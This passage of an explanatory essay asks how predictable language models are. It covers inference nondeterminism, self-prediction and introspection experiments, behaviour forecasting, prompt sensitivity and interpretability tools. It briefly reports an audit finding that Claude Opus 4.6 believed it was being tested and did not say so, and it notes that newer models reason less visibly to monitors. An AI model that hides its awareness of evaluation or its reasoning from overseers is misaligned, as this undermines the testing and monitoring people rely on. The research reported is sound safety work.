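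The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In one demonstration, Thinking Machines summed four numbers and their negatives, which add up to exactly zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

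Thinking Machines found that when a language model answers a question, the order varies because the server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The scores for one user's question therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and every later token depends on that choice. Many engineers had believed that the order varied because thousands of processor cores work at once and finish in an unpredictable sequence, but a graphics chip that repeats one large multiplication on the same numbers gives exactly the same result every time.

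After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model. Other server software soon offered the same option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each in which the normal settings gave up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode gave only one output in every test.

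So claim 1, that a deterministic program is predictable, holds if the input includes everything that affects the result. Other users' requests are part of that input, and the company that runs the server could in principle record and replay them. A customer cannot know what other people will ask in the same fraction of a second, so to that customer the server behaves like Hadley's automaton with the nanosecond clock.

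### Models that predict themselves

Replay predicts a model's output only by running a copy of the model. If a more powerful program can reverse-engineer any other, as claim 2 says, then a strong model that has studied a weaker one should be able to predict the weaker model's output without running a copy. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) tested something close to this with models that are now long out of date.

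Binder and colleagues asked each model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations. For example, they asked what the second character of its answer would be if it had to continue a list of animals, whether it would continue a series with an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brought in more money. The model had to answer at once, without writing out its reasoning. They then gave it the real task at a temperature of 0 and checked its prediction.

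At first the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task that were not in the training. They also trained a second model on the same examples, so that it too learned to predict the first. These were the results for two of the models:

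| Target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was generally the more capable model, but Llama predicted itself almost 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples wouldn't have closed the gap.

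The self-trained models were also better at estimating the probabilities of their own answers. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give a 70% probability that the second character is "a". Training reduced Llama's average error on such a task from 23 percentage points to 8.7. Training another model to predict Llama's behaviour, or Llama to predict another's, brought much less improvement. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, its predictions of itself changed too. Where its old and new behaviour differed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7%, although it had not been trained on questions about the new behaviour.

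Binder and colleagues conclude that the models have a limited form of introspection, meaning that they can access facts about themselves that are not in their training data. They suggest that a model briefly simulates its own answer. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", it might work out internally that it would say "Fuji", and then that the second letter is "u". A model can perhaps work out one word in a single step of calculation, but not a whole story. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. None could beat the constant guess at predicting the main character's name in a story it would write, or the length of its own reply.

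The advantage also disappeared on a more practical question, whether a model would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%, against a baseline of 50%.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that general ability is enough to reverse-engineer another program. But the two predictors had different access. GPT-4o had seen a sample of Llama's answers, while Llama made its predictions using the same weights that would produce the answer. As with the program that beat KataGo, better access mattered more than general strength. A predictor with a copy of Llama's weights could have run the model and been right nearly every time.

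### Self-knowledge or similarity

A model might predict itself well without introspecting. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model. If Llama answers questions about itself from its general sense of what is likely, that sense will fit Llama's behaviour better than GPT-4o's sense would. A model closely related to Llama might predict Llama's behaviour just as well.

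To separate the two explanations, they compared 21 open models on pairs of sentences such as "The keys are lost" and "The keys is lost". They measured each model's preference directly, as the difference between the log probabilities it gave the two sentences. They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as one with the same design and training but different random starting weights.

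The more similar two models were, the better one's stated preferences matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond the effect of similarity. Even within one model, stated preferences and probabilities agreed only weakly.

This weakens the case for introspection but doesn't settle it. Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues found that models had almost no ability to predict themselves before such training. But Binder and colleagues didn't train a near twin of Llama to predict it. For someone who only wants predictions, it may not matter much whether they come from introspection or from similarity between models. A similar model is a rough copy of the target, so asking it what it would do is a rough kind of replay.

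Later results are mixed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Lindsey looked for self-knowledge that similarity could not explain. He recorded the pattern of activity that an idea, such as text in capital letters, produces inside a Claude model. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the idea about 20% of the time, before it could have shown up in anything they had written. So the models have some access to their internal activity, but it usually fails.

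In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter test, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computing or less. They had four models from OpenAI and Google write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models did. The experiment may be unfair, because the software applies the temperature after the network has finished its calculation, so there may be nothing inside the network to notice.

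*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a clearer advantage. A model explained its behaviour, and a second model used the explanation to predict what the first would do in other cases. The model's own explanations improved these predictions more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had seen only its inputs and outputs. Some of this advantage could come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning.

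*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for models explaining or predicting their own behaviour. A stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although in another pair of models one test did show a benefit from self-prediction. The explaining model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself. Any advantage a model gets from knowledge of itself is therefore small and depends on the task.

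### Forecasts from samples and records

Predictions matter most to developers, who want to know how a model will behave before millions of people use it. They usually run the model many times and count how often each behaviour occurs. This works well for common behaviour in situations they can set up, but it can easily miss rare behaviour. In the Feynman experiment, eight of 1,000 replies contained "New York City". At that rate, 100 runs would have a 45% chance of missing it. If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, 1,000 test runs have a 99.9% chance of missing it, yet it will happen about a hundred times a day in a service with a hundred million daily conversations.

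Counting also says little about situations that differ from the test. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares several ways of forecasting how often a model will behave in a certain way on a set of test questions. Its measure is the correlation between forecast and fact, which is 0 for a useless forecast and 1 for forecasts that rise and fall exactly with the facts:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
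| The model reads a general description of the behaviour | 0.04 |
| New, similar scenarios test the model | 0.14 |
| The model reads a record of its own past behaviour | 0.19 |
| The model reads the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Another model reads the record of past behaviour | 0.28 |

All of these are low. Random variation in the measurements limits the highest possible correlation, but even a model that read the exact questions typically reached less than a third of that limit. The outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, made better use of a model's record than the model itself did, so the useful information was in the record, not in any private self-knowledge.

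Running the model on similar scenarios took the most computation of any method, yet it did surprisingly badly. The one important exception was harmful actions by models working as agents, for which its correlation was 0.56. Developers who test for such actions in one set of scenarios therefore learn something about how the model will act in others, which apparently isn't true of most of its other behaviour.

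One reason for the poor results is that small details of a request can have large effects. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automatic system that looks for unexpected behaviour in replies to mostly real user requests and then changes the request to find the cause. One request contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
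}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the system renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, which doesn't change what the function does, only one reply in 30 was wrong, so the original names had caused most of the errors. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained "I'm hooked on being accepted", but kept it a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted".

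Such causes are often obvious afterwards, but few people would have guessed them. Finding one costs about one or two dollars, because the system needs only five to fifteen experiments with about 30 replies each. The experiments are replays with a small change to the input each time. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given change would affect their own behaviour. The models improved even on requests from a source that was not in the training, though the researchers do not take this as evidence of introspection.

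### Reading a model's internal activity

If counting replies is too crude, the remaining option is to understand the calculation that produces them. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic set out the aim of what they called mechanistic interpretability. They wanted to work like a programmer who tries to "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code" (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). The comparison leaves out one difficulty, which is that a neural network, unlike compiled software, never had source code with names and purposes.

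The two best-known teams in this field have since moved away from seeking a complete account of how models work. In December 2025, Smith and his colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make AI safe. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand fully how networks work by taking them apart into components and describing how these interact. He reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

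The change came partly because safety work was urgent. Developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method of translating the numbers inside a target model into ordinary words. One model writes a description of a list of these numbers, and a second model has to recover the numbers from the description alone. The two are trained to make the recovery accurate, so the description has to contain much of the information in the numbers. The training does not directly reward descriptions for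 being true or easy to understand, but they mostly read as plausible. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. Other methods supported these findings.

Karvonen and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, tested whether describing what a model is thinking about helps predict what it will do. They gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed change to the request, and asked how likely the change was to alter a particular behaviour of the target model. The predictor could use one of three tools for reading the target's activity, including the translation method. None of the tools made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after another model spent a night trying to improve how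 the tools were used.

The descriptions nearly always included both the detail that the change would affect and the behaviour itself, but almost never presented one as the cause of the other. For changes that did alter the behaviour, the translations included such a link in only 0.6% of cases. In earlier tests, the same kinds of tool had helped investigators find an unusual behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. It is probably easier to notice one prominent behaviour that someone has added than to work out which of many ordinary influences determined a particular reply.

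Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor change anything inside the target, because that would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also left out behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording of the prompt. The full range of a model's behaviour is therefore harder to predict than the behaviour they tested.

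Researchers at the company Goodfire think that the field gave up too early on understanding individual neurons, the units in a network that each combine numbers from other units and pass on a result. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous one in an image network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and most researchers concluded that networks squeeze many ideas into each neuron more or less arbitrarily. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes this apparent jumble to the design of the early networks and to weak tools for studying them. He had found almost no neurons that made sense in the last layer of one early image network. When the design included ordinary later improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer made sense. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand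 most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that short descriptions of neurons in language models can predict when those neurons will be active. According to a post by testingthewaters, the researchers could also remove the weakest 92% of the neurons' activity in one type of model, and its error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether this holds for those companies' unpublished designs.

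If Goodfire is right, researchers will have a much better list of a language model's parts than they expected, but they would still have to work out what the parts do together. Anyone can state what each instruction of Antihydra does, but nobody has been able to work out from those instructions whether the machine will stop. A language model is a less extreme case because it always finishes each step, but each reply depends on a huge number of neurons and on all the tokens before it.

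### People and models at the same task

The most direct way to test Claim 3, that people are less predictable than programs, is to give both the same task. In *How Random is Random?* (2024), Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg asked language models to produce random series of imaginary coin tosses, and looked for the biases that psychologists have found in people. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed nearly every human bias in the test, and showed them more strongly than people do. The older GPT-3.5 behaved more randomly. A predictor that relied on those biases would therefore have done better against the two newer programs than against a typical person. All three models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

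A language model can be bad at producing random coin flips even with a random number generator built in, because the generator only picks among tokens according to the odds that the network has set. If the network gives tails a probability of 80% after three heads in a row, a predictor that always guesses tails at that point will be right 80% of the time, however good the generator is. At a temperature of 0, on a server that gives repeatable results, the series is the same each time, so anyone who has seen it once can predict it perfectly.

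That last kind of predictability has no human counterpart. Participants changed some of their answers when Park and colleagues surveyed them a second time. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of earlier questions, and with the right settings it will repeat its answers word for word.

Without replay, the gap between people and models looks much smaller. The better forecasts of models' behaviour in *Strangers to Themselves* had correlations of 0.24 and 0.28, not far above the 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found for simulations of particular people. The tasks were too different for these figures to show that models are slightly easier to predict. But the figures do suggest that forecasting what a model will do in a new situation, from descriptions and past behaviour, is hard in much the same way as forecasting what a person will do.
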